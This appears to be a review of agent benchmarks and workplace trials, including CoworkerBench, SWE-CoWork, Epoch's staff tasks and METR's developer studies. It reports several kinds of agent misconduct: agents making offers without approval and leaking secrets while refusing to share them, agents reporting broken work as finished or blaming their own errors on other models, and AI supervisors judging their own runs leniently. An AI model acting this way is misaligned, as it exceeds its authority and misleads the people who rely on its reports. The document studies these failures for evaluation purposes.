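The Remote Labor Index left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. CoworkerBench, a benchmark from November 2026, mostly tests how agents deal with other people. It gives an agent an office job for one simulated day, among colleagues played by AI models, and checks what the agent gets done and whether it decides, promises or reveals things it shouldn't. The best agent completed 68.2% of the days without a mistake on a single run. Professionals working alone completed 6.2% of a small selection of the days, under conditions that were much harder for them.

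### How a simulated day works

Barres and colleagues built 100 workdays in 60 occupations, from customer service to auditing and logistics. The agent starts the day knowing its job title, name and email address, and has a folder of material that any new employee would get, such as the company handbook and notes on current work. Everything else is already in its inbox or arrives during the day, and nobody gives the agent a list of tasks.

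CoworkerBench has 482 colleagues, or about five per day. Each has a role, some authority and goals that may conflict with the agent's. A colleague acts only when something the agent sends or changes reaches it, or when the day's script requires it to, for example by making a request at a certain time. The script sets the exact wording of about a third of the messages in which colleagues speak first, and the AI model writes the rest. Barres et al. discard any run in which a scripted event didn't happen as written.

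The simulated clock moves forward 30 seconds with each turn the agent takes, however long the model needs to respond. An agent therefore misses a deadline only because it did things in the wrong order or waited too long, not because its model is slow.

When the day ends, an AI judge reads the emails, files and records that the agent left behind and goes through a list of checks. The benchmark has 566 checks, between five and six per day on average. Of these, 404 require the agent to do something and 162 forbid an action. The agent passes the day only if it passes every check. Each check includes a note of where in the day's material the agent could have learned what was expected.

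### The advertiser's replacement slot

On one of the days, the agent is the programming director of a TV station. A network broadcast displaces a local show that matters to an advertiser. The agent has to update the listings, send the new schedule to the staff who place the commercials, and keep the control room and the newsroom informed. It may not offer the advertiser another slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. This rule is in the advertiser's contract, which the agent has in its files.

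GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent in the study, attempted this working day three times. It passed all 12 checks on one attempt. On the other two, it offered the advertiser a slot before the sales manager had agreed. It later tried to withdraw one of those offers, but the advertiser had already read it.

Deciding what to broadcast is different from promising airtime to a customer, and the agent could have read the contract before making the offer. One could still argue that a programming director is entitled to fill an empty slot, and Claude Fable 5.2 took that view when Barres and colleagues asked it whether the agent had handled the day well. A human director who hadn't read the contract could have made the same mistake, and the station would then have had to honour the offer or disappoint the advertiser.

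### Results

The table shows the five best models and the weakest of the 11 tested, each at its highest tested reasoning setting.

| Agent | Days passed on a single run | At least once in three runs | On all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 61.0% | 40.0% |
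| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 13.7% | 28.0% | 3.0% |

GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 look almost equal on a single run, but GPT-6 Astra is much more predictable. It passed some runs and failed others on 21% of the days, compared with 47% for Opus 5.5.

GPT-6.2 Astra had mixed results on 32 days. On half of them, it failed at least one run by doing something it was not supposed to do. A second attempt can't undo that kind of mistake, because someone has already received the offer or learned the secret.

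Agents have improved quickly at this work. Barres and colleagues also ran six models from earlier in 2026 on the same days. GPT-5.5, released in April, passed 20.3% of them on a single run, less than a third of the share GPT-6.2 Astra passed in November.

### Technical and organisational difficulty

Barres and colleagues sorted the checks by what makes them difficult. The difficulty is technical if the agent can pass the check alone, with the goal, information and authority it was given. It is organisational if the right action depends on other people: who has to approve something, who owns a decision, or who is allowed to know about it. For example, writing to the advertiser is technically easy, but the agent has to know that the sales manager must agree first, which is an organisational difficulty.

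Across the 11 models, agents passed an average of 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones. Their lowest pass rate was 61.3%, on the 74 organisational checks that test discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence or raising a colleague's mistake in private.

Barres and colleagues deliberately kept the technical side of each day easy, so this gap doesn't mean that organisational work is harder for agents than technical work in general. On DAYJOB, where the agent works alone on large folders of files, the same generation of models failed most of the tasks. But CoworkerBench shows that an agent can do all the technical work properly and still fail the day. On days that had both kinds of check, the three strongest configurations failed 305 runs, and in 79% of those runs they had passed every technical check.

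The most common failure of discretion was to reveal a secret while refusing to share it. An agent might decline to say why a colleague is absent, but add that it hopes the treatment goes well. Such refusals accounted for 20% of all failures on the discretion and fairness checks, and 29% of those by the three strongest configurations. More capable agents rarely overlook that something is confidential, but the wording of their refusals can still reveal it.

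### Thinking longer

Most AI companies let users choose how much a model reasons before it acts. CoworkerBench tested nine of the models at two of these settings. With more reasoning, failures fell by 30% on checks that require an action (from 17.9 to 12.5 per 100), but by only 10% on checks that forbid one (from 27.9 to 25.1).

Much of the improvement came from agents no longer signing off hours early or sleeping through deadlines. Longer reasoning helps an agent notice unfinished work, but apparently does less to make it consider whether the work is its responsibility. The evidence for this difference is fairly good but not conclusive, because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance when Barres and colleagues compared the two kinds of check within each day.

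The extra reasoning also costs money. Opus 5.5 gained the most, rising from 20.2% of days to 47.0%, while its cost rose from $0.33 to $2.55 per day. Fable 5.2's cost rose from $1.05 to $7.54 per day, and its gain of about nine points could be due to chance.

### Fifty-four professionals in the agent's place

Few agent benchmarks have a human baseline as well documented as CoworkerBench's. Barres and colleagues recruited 54 US professionals in business and financial operations with five to ten years of experience, 45 of whom had managed people. They had the same inbox, files and colleagues as the agents, and the same AI judge graded them. They earned $100 per workday and up to $50 more for the checks they met, with no reward for speed. Each did two practice days first.

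In the main experiment, 21 of them did the same eight days, four alone and four with an AI assistant based on GPT-6 Astra.

| On the same eight days | Checks met | Days fully passed |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals alone | 39.6% | 6.2% |
| Professionals with the assistant | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 79.1% | 54.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.6% | 20.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.0% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 58.7% | 0.0% |

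The 6.2% is five perfect days out of 81. The professionals missed far more than the agents did, although the weakest agents never had a perfect day on these eight.

People using GPT-6 Astra fully passed almost three times the share of days that GPT-6 Astra did alone, even though they met fewer checks. They may have caught the model's errors of judgement, but the choice of days favoured them, since the researchers had picked these eight partly because models mostly fail them on judgement. In a second experiment, 33 professionals with the assistant did days from a wider selection of 28 and fully passed 19.8%, compared with 46.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone. The assistant couldn't open spreadsheets or documents, which mattered more on those days.

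Barres and colleagues also compared people and agents by kind of check, on the 186 human workdays whose grading matched the final version of the benchmark:

| Kind of check | Professionals | Average agent | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Organisational, other than discretion | 53% | 74% | 95% |
| Discretion and fairness | 56% | 57% | 80% |

The average agent scored well above the professionals on two of the three kinds of check. On the third, discretion and fairness, it led by one point, with a margin of error from 11 points behind to 15 points ahead. There were only 20 checks of this kind. GPT-6.2 Astra scored above the professionals on all three.

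The professionals had the assistant on 126 of the 186 days, so their column doesn't measure how people perform unaided. Across the whole study, the assistant did most or all of the work on more than half of the days when it was available. Some of the indiscretions counted against the professionals may therefore have come from the assistant, GPT-6 Astra. The table can't show whether people working alone keep confidences better than agents do.

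### What beating these professionals shows

The professionals' biggest handicap was the simulated clock, which ran eight times faster than real time so that a working day took at most an hour. A professional who spent two minutes reading a contract used 16 simulated minutes, while an agent could read it in a single turn, which took 30 simulated seconds.

The professionals were also new to the company, as were the agents, but an agent can take in a handbook at once, while a person normally learns a workplace's rules over weeks. On 98 of 254 days, the professionals said they had never met such a situation before. They found the simulated colleagues terser and more formal than real ones, and the rules about hierarchy stricter than at their own workplaces.

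For these reasons Barres and colleagues call the human scores a floor: professionals would do better in normal conditions. They very likely would, but nobody knows how much better. The participants explained 286 of the checks they missed, and thought they would, or probably would, have met 204 of them in their own jobs. If the same share applied to everything the professionals missed when working alone, their score would rise from 39.6% to about 83%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's 79.1% on those days.

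However, the participants' estimates of their own scores bore no relation to their actual scores and were 27 points too high on average. They often insisted that they had done what a check required. The researchers looked into 79 such claims and found that the judge had been wrong about two and that four checks had been unfair. Counting all six as met would raise the scores in the main experiment by only 0.7 points. An experienced employee might therefore be level with the best agent or still far behind it.

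The result shows that the best agents can take over an unfamiliar job at short notice and handle it better than a professional who has under an hour to do so. That might be useful to a company that needs to cover an absence. The result is weaker evidence that agents can replace the person who normally does the job, who already knows details such as which customer has an unusual contract.

### Days that models had failed

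A random working day would probably be easier than those in CoworkerBench, so the 68.2% is also not an estimate of how often an agent would get through an ordinary day at the office. AI coding agents generated 3,354 candidate workdays, and the researchers kept 100. At least one of four models had failed each of those 100 at least once, and all four had failed 46 of them.

This selection puts those four models, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at a disadvantage against the others. It also makes agents look worse compared with people, because nobody removed the days that people found easy. The fast clock has the opposite effect on that comparison.

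### Simulated colleagues and an AI judge

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash plays all the colleagues. To find out how much this matters, Barres et al. had Kimi K3.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra play them instead on 30 of the days. None of the three agents tested scored significantly differently, though changes of less than about ten points would have been hard to detect. The experiment included no human colleagues, who may be less patient, misunderstand a message or never answer it. An agent that does well here might struggle with them.

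DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is also the judge. Ten human reviewers graded some of the same checks without seeing its decisions, and agreed with it 93.1% of the time and with each other 90.4% of the time. Its mistakes on whole days were all lenient. After the reviewers had discussed their disagreements, they failed eight of 73 runs that the judge had passed, and passed none that it had failed. If the judge was equally lenient with GPT-6.2 Astra, the agent's true score would be about 61% instead of 68.2%. This correction is rough because the reviewed runs came from two other models and mostly from earlier versions of the days.

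The judge is less reliable when grading whether an agent kept a confidence. Reviewers agreed with it on 81.7% of these checks, compared with 93.6% of the others. Whether a vague refusal gives away a secret is partly a matter of opinion, so the low scores for discretion are less certain than the other scores.

The written checks were essential. Five of the tested models read 446 runs without seeing the checks and judged whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of them objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. They read the two days on which GPT-6.2 Astra made the unapproved offer a total of 30 times and approved every time. Three of the models were also noticeably more lenient toward their own runs than toward those of other models. If a company has one agent supervise another, the supervisor is therefore likely to miss most mistakes of this kind unless someone has written down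 what to look for.

That finding suits Mercor, where the study's corresponding author works, because the company sells the expert labour used to write such checks. Barres and colleagues have released the code and all 100 days, so other researchers can check the results.

### Software projects with 26 colleagues: SWE-CoWork

The technical work in CoworkerBench is easy, but most jobs combine difficult work with dependence on other people. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests this combination in software development. It has 101 assignments, each in a different real project, and each agent works in a simulated company with 26 colleagues.

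*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the study, shows how much patience this requires. The agent gets an introduction of about 200 words and has eight hours. The rest of the requirements are spread across an average of six colleagues, as well as documents, chats and old code changes, some of which contradict each other. The reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines of code in 60 files on average, so the tasks are far bigger than the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified.

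Hidden tests check the result, and an assignment counts as finished only if all of its tests pass. Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% of the tests for new behaviour and finished seven assignments, while GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% and finished eight. None of the other nine models finished more than one.

Xuan also reports an experiment that separates the difficulty of finding out what to build from the difficulty of building it. When GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, got the complete requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but finished no more assignments. Finding out the requirements was therefore an obstacle, but the programming was also too large for the agents to get everything right.

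On average, Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the responsible colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was that it never returned to the question in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, according to Cornelißen. It also failed to carry out many requirements that it knew about.

Opus 5.5's reports to colleagues were also unreliable. It declared 826 requirements finished, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. A manager who trusted the handover note would have released broken software. Agents in Artificial Analysis's browser-based office test similarly reported most of their flawed files as done.

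### Nine-hour days: ORGWorld

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes a benchmark closer to CoworkerBench. It has 56 simulated nine-hour workdays, each with 15 colleagues, nine business systems and a company handbook. The agent has to keep up with routine requests while advancing a project that involves several departments and includes work only colleagues can complete. New events during the day can change what is most urgent.

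Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). With so few days, each score has a margin of error of about 12 or 13 percentage points. Thirteen of the 18 models tested solved less than 20% of the days, so choosing the right model matters more here than in the office software tests, where the best models are nearly tied.

| | CoworkerBench | SWE-CoWork | ORGWorld |
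|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 workdays | 101 software assignments | 56 workdays |
| Simulated colleagues per task | About 5 | 26 | 15 |
| Grader | AI model with written checks | Automated tests | Program |
| Best agent | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Tasks completed in full | 68.2% | 7.9% | 69.6% |

All three benchmarks require the agent to get everything right, so SWE-CoWork's low score comes mainly from the size of its assignments. The similar scores on the other two are harder to interpret. ORGWorld is graded by a program, which avoids the leniency of an AI judge, but a program can check for a prohibited action more easily than for a tactless hint. Barres et al. also note that the colleagues in ORGWorld speak lines written in advance, while those in CoworkerBench mostly choose their own words and can put pressure on the agent.

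Neither SWE-CoWork nor ORGWorld reports how people score in the agent's role. Few professionals could write 3,000 lines of code for an unfamiliar project in eight hours, so most might finish fewer assignments than GPT-6 Astra, which finished eight. An experienced office worker might score above 69.6% on ORGWorld's routine requests, but the professionals' results on CoworkerBench are a reason not to assume so.

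## Real assignments at work: Epoch's staff tasks and METR's developer trials

CoworkerBench and similar benchmarks take place in invented companies. An employer can instead give an agent assignments that its own staff do, and judge the results by the same standards. Epoch AI did this with six models in October 2026, and the two best met 65% of its requirements on average. METR has used real work to study whether experienced programmers finish their own tasks sooner when they may use AI. They were slower with AI in early 2025. By the end of that year they were probably faster, but METR could not reliably measure the difference because many of them avoided working without AI.

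### Eleven tasks from Epoch's staff

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five areas of work covered by the 11 tasks: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much background information as a new employee would get, and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

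Epoch graded the deliverables against rubrics of what it expects from employees. It would be willing to hand over a task to a model that scores 100%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65%, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

With a score of 65%, the models may still have done less than 65% of the work, because they could have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that take a person longest. In research design, for instance, they suggested promising topics but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

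One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes undermined a whole assignment. In a pilot experiment, a small trial meant to find problems before a full study, Astra tested other AI models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setting had caused them.

Suppose the models would answer 90% of the questions correctly with enough tokens. If 22% of the runs end early and 90% of the rest are correct, the models score only about 70%. Readers would think the models are much weaker than they are, even if every calculation in the report was right.

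Fable 5.1 failed more visibly on a design task. It had many examples of Epoch's style to follow, but it crammed so much information into one graphic that the result was too cluttered to communicate well. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

The best models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgement, such as interpreting results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the coding and analysis.

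Epoch removed one task, basic charting, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing the task lowers the average only slightly. If the leaders had scored 100% on it, and it had counted equally with the other 11, their average would have been about 68%. But if Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay far below 100% while agents take over more of its work.

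### How far Epoch's result applies elsewhere

Epoch is one small employer, and much of its work is unusual, such as designing experiments on AI models or tracking the construction of data centres. The 65% is a rough figure even for Epoch's own work, because the test has only about two tasks for each area of work and each model attempted them once. If a model's scores varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over 11 tasks would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

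The graders know Epoch's house style, and the rubrics reflect what Epoch wants. That suits an employer deciding whether to hand over its own tasks to an agent, but a skilled designer from another company might also lose points at first. An employer with looser standards might accept work that Epoch would send back.

Hong and colleagues show the designer's chart but give no rubric scores for employees in their summary. Staff might not score 100% on a first attempt, especially without comments from colleagues. A score of 100% is Epoch's standard for finished work, so the models, at 65%, may be closer to an employee's first draft than to that standard.

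Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models and four others all fell short of the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 scored 166 in October, but Epoch changed the index's statistical method in between (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*), which may explain part of the difference.

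The models may have kept improving even though they fell short of the standard again, since a model that rose from 65% to 90% would still fall short. Epoch's models also had to find their own mistakes, while Mollick pointed out the faults in the Auden website and let the model correct them. That difference may explain why the verdict seems to conflict with what Mollick wrote in the same month, that Fable 5.2 was "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks.

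### A researcher tries to automate his own job

Epoch's tests grew out of an experiment by its researcher Anson Ho, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026). Ho gave agents three tasks that Epoch's staff had done, mostly from his own work. He chose tasks he expected to be hard for AI and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. A task counted as done only if he would use the result in practice. He also forecast when agents would succeed on their first try.

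| Task | Result in February 2026 | Ho's chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from survey data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with too many small errors | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move an article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | Main text copied to Substack, footnotes made up | 10% | Mid-2028 |

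The economic model has more than 40 parameters and is hard to solve numerically. Claude Code quickly produced a website that worked and looked good. Many of its predictions were far from those of the official version, but a visitor who didn't know the original would have had no reason to doubt them.

Claude Opus 4.5's first draft of the article had no graphs and left out some of the survey's questions. After about 40 comments from Ho over two rounds, the draft had graphs but still contained inaccuracies, unexplained terms and stilted writing. Ho decided that starting again would be easier than correcting it.

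Ho usually needs about two hours to publish an article. Claude, working through a browser, had trouble even copying the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied it to Substack but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the unfinished article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

Some of these results may already be out of date. Ho based the first forecast partly on METR's time horizon, which he expected to reach about one day by the end of 2026. He guessed that the website would take a person several days, and the time horizon has since reached about a work week. The best agents also now click and type almost without error in Artificial Analysis' browser test, although that test used Microsoft's programs rather than Substack. But Epoch's October tasks included interactive data tools and short research articles, and no model could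 reliably do the work to Epoch's standard.

Ho doesn't expect to lose his job as soon as agents can do all three tasks. The tasks are only part of his work, and he would spend the time he saved on other things. If an AI wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, the staff would still have to follow the guest's answers and ask good follow-up questions. Ho thinks that people who treat a job as a short list of tasks will expect it to be automated sooner than it is.

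### METR's first trial: slower with AI

METR's trials left people in charge of the work and measured how long it took them. METR (2026) summarises the first trial, from early 2025, in an update on the second. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR paid them $150 an hour. METR randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each task, then compared how long the two groups of tasks took.

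Developers who choose when to use AI will probably use it where they expect it to help most. The tasks they do with AI would then differ from those they do without it, so simply comparing times would be misleading. Random assignment prevents this, as long as developers submit all their tasks and finish them.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The slowdown could have been very small, but the data provided little evidence that AI was making these developers faster.

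The developers thought that AI was speeding them up, as Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research*. They were wrong, even though they were judging their own work on projects they knew well, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them.

The slowdown METR found is now out of date. METR collected the data between February and June 2025, and coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex became much more common among open-source developers during that year.

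### The second trial: too few tasks without AI

METR started a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The new developers' projects were more varied and included smaller, less mature ones. METR paid $50 an hour this time.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
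|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original group | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025 | Ten from the original group | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025 | 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero change, so neither result alone establishes a speedup. Bowley criticises posts that presented the 18% as a general productivity gain. That figure comes from only ten developers, and METR considers the trial's data unreliable.

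The ten returning developers' result differs from the original group's by somewhat more than chance would easily explain, if the two estimates are independent. But these ten may not have been typical of the original group, because they had agreed to another trial with about half their tasks done without AI, and some other developers no longer wanted to work without it.

METR thinks developers' reluctance to work without AI made AI look less helpful than it was. Some developers stayed out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

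Keeping tasks back can change the trial's result. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take 20 hours without AI. If AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to two hours each, all ten would take 146 hours instead of 200, a saving of 27%. But if the developer submits only the seven unaffected tasks, the trial will find no saving, however carefully METR assigns the tasks and measures the time.

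Random assignment can't correct for this, because the developer has removed the tasks before METR assigns them. The bias also gets worse as AI improves, since developers least want to do by hand the tasks on which AI saves the most time. METR's pay cut probably made more developers reluctant, but METR considers their higher expectations of AI the main reason.

Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they couldn't use AI for, and one finished none of them. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they found it hard to say how much time each had taken. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so a difference in time doesn't measure the difference in the value of their work.

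METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound, though it calls the data only very weak evidence of the speedup's size. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states less cautiously that the new data suggest a "material acceleration" from recent models, which is plausible, although its size is unknown.

Developers' refusal to work without AI may show only what they expect from it, and the first group's expectations were wrong. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) helps to test this possibility with the new data. Before METR assigned the tasks, developers had predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The estimated speedup was 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

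The developers' predictions therefore seem to have been somewhat informative, which supports METR's view that the missing tasks would have raised the estimate. But 12% is far smaller than the tenfold difference one developer described. The trial doesn't show whether developers still overestimated how much AI helps or withheld most of the tasks on which it helps enormously.

### Other ways to measure a speedup

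METR is considering several changes to the design. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more developers to work without AI. METR could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from withholding tasks, but then developers would no longer be doing their own work. Or it could have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but those who most value AI might refuse to join.

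Using records of ordinary work avoids having to persuade people to work without AI. METR lists a study of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own technical staff, intended to put an upper bound on productivity gains from AI. But nobody did the same work without AI, so researchers have to estimate how long that would have taken.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the period from 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean eight times as much research. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers.

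This estimate is much larger than the speedups in METR's trial, but it describes newer models and people at a leading AI company. It also assumes that code is as useful and concise per line as it was before 2025. Agents can write more lines without doing more useful work, and the maintainers in METR's SWE-bench study complained about wordy code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The estimate is a reason to expect larger gains in 2026 than in 2025, but confirming their size would require a trial.

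### Replacing a worker and helping one

Epoch tested whether an agent could replace a worker on a task, while METR tested whether AI helped a worker finish sooner. An agent that can't replace a worker can still save them time. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours, and an agent produces a draft that meets 65% of the rubric and takes one hour to check. A draft with that score might need three and a half hours of repairs, which would save the employee five and a half hours. It might instead need nine hours of repairs because the central experiment has to be run again, which would save no time.

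Ho's article is an example of the second kind of draft. After about 40 comments, he thought it would be easier to write it himself. The basic charts are an example of useful help, since Epoch has automated part of the work but still employs designers.

METR's result doesn't answer Epoch's question either. Programmers might finish their tasks 18% sooner with an agent that couldn't complete any of those tasks alone. The people in the trial corrected the agent and decided when the code was finished, while Epoch's agents had to do both themselves.

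AI that helps workers can still reduce the number an employer needs. If ten programmers spent all their time on tasks that AI shortened by 18%, about eight could do the same amount of work. The employer might cut two jobs or keep all ten and build more software. Neither a test of agents working alone nor a trial that measures only time can predict that choice.

Epoch could combine the two kinds of test by randomly choosing which assignments its staff do with an agent and which they do without one, and also giving each assignment to an agent working alone. If it graded all the results against the same rubric, without telling the graders who had done the work, it could measure how much time agents save its staff and how often agents could do the work alone.

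## Why a high score may not carry over to open-ended work

Work is open-ended when nobody has fully stated its goal, inputs or standard of success at the start. A manager who asks an employee to find out why customers are leaving hasn't said which data to use or what a good answer would look like. Most benchmarks specify all three before the agent begins. For several reasons, some better supported than others, their scores may overstate how well agents would handle the manager's request.

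### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. They had an AI model match benchmark tasks with the jobs and skills in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

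The tasks were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, which account for only 7.6% of US employment. Three other fields also do most of their work on computers but had very few tasks:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues think developers favour work that is easy to describe and check. Newer benchmarks such as Harvey LAB have filled some of the gaps in coverage. Few people have tested agents on management, but that doesn't mean agents are bad at it.

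Some benchmarks deliberately cover only part of the economy. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the strongest models are most valuable. Their benchmark covers 11 of these fields, including chip design and finance, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. Choosing fields this way makes sense for tracking the strongest models, but the scores don't show whether an agent can do an insurance clerk's job.

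Benchmarks also leave out much of what happens between colleagues. *Harder Than the Task* gives the example of a human resources employee who must determine some workers' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees. These sources may contradict each other, and some of the information may be confidential.

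Barres and colleagues checked 522 prominent benchmarks for six such organisational conditions, including who holds the information, who has authority to decide, and whether circumstances change during the work. Sixty percent of the papers mention at least one condition, but only 23% (118 benchmarks) claim to build one into the test, and 16% measure its effect separately. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are not among the 118. Just four benchmarks include information that the agent can get only from colleagues.

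An AI model classified the benchmarks from their papers, so it would have missed any condition that a paper didn't describe. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, which published CoworkerBench to measure what they found missing. Their survey also contains evidence that the gap is closing. Papers claimed an organisational condition for one in 49 benchmarks published before 2023, compared with 42 of 129 published in 2026.

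### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam*, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), is meant to test agents in every industry whose work is mainly digital. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 subfields. By its developers' count, 13 of those subfields appear in none of 16 major earlier benchmarks. Experts contributed projects they had already finished, many of which took days or weeks. The developers published only about a tenth of the tasks, to limit contamination.

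In most cases, a program compares the agent's deliverable with the expert's. Many tasks have a condition that the agent must meet to get any credit. In a machining task, for example, the agent gets zero if the cutting tool collides with anything. Otherwise, the program measures how accurate the finished part would be. An agent passes a task only with full credit.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Codex with GPT-5.5: passed | Average score | Claude Code with Fable 5: passed | Average score |
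|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7 | 34.3% | 63.4 |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0 | 20.9% | 34.1 |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2 | 0% | 5.2 |

Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the public tasks, the best result in the study. The same agent scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, so its high score on command-line work didn't carry over to this wider range of jobs. These tasks are also longer and harder, so the change of field explains only part of the drop.

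The differences between fields are better evidence that coverage matters. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 averaged roughly 55% to 85% in their best fields, which included computational mathematics, and less than 25% in education. Sun and colleagues attributed about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They concluded that the agent lacked specialist knowledge more often than it lacked the skill to carry out a plan.

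These results are from mid-2026. OpenAI lists Agents' Last Exam among GPT-6 Astra's record results, so the best score is probably higher now. The main results include no human score. The experts had completed their own projects, but a colleague given the same files and five-hour limit might fail many of them.

### Does a benchmark measure what its name suggests?

A benchmark can cover the right field and still measure the wrong ability. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters*, which reviewed 445 articles from leading AI conferences, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

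In 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, the main tool is supposed to be a program with a graphical interface, such as design software. Agents mostly avoided these programs and wrote scripts instead. A score earned this way doesn't measure whether the agent can use the software. That may not matter to an employer who only needs the finished file, but it does if colleagues have to continue the project in that software.

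Combining many benchmarks into one number can also hide differences between subject areas. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index but trailed Fable 5.1 on the software version, 164 to 167. An employer who chose a coding agent by the overall index would have picked the model with the lower software score.

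Poor validity can also make agents' scores too low, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified did. The way developers choose tasks is therefore a stronger reason than poor validity to expect agents to do worse at open-ended work.

### Choosing and training on tasks that a program can grade

Sun and colleagues reject tasks such as "Design an RPG game with monsters" because a program has nothing to check the result against. Reproducing an existing role-playing game is suitable because a program can compare the maps, characters and events. But an agent that copies a game never has to decide what would make a new one fun to play. GDPval uses human graders, so it can include less rigid work, but Finley and colleagues note that even there, expert graders rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified.

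AI companies train models on tasks similar to those in the tests. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, gets a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If a program does the scoring, the model can practise millions of times at little cost. Newsroom America reports that this training has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction.

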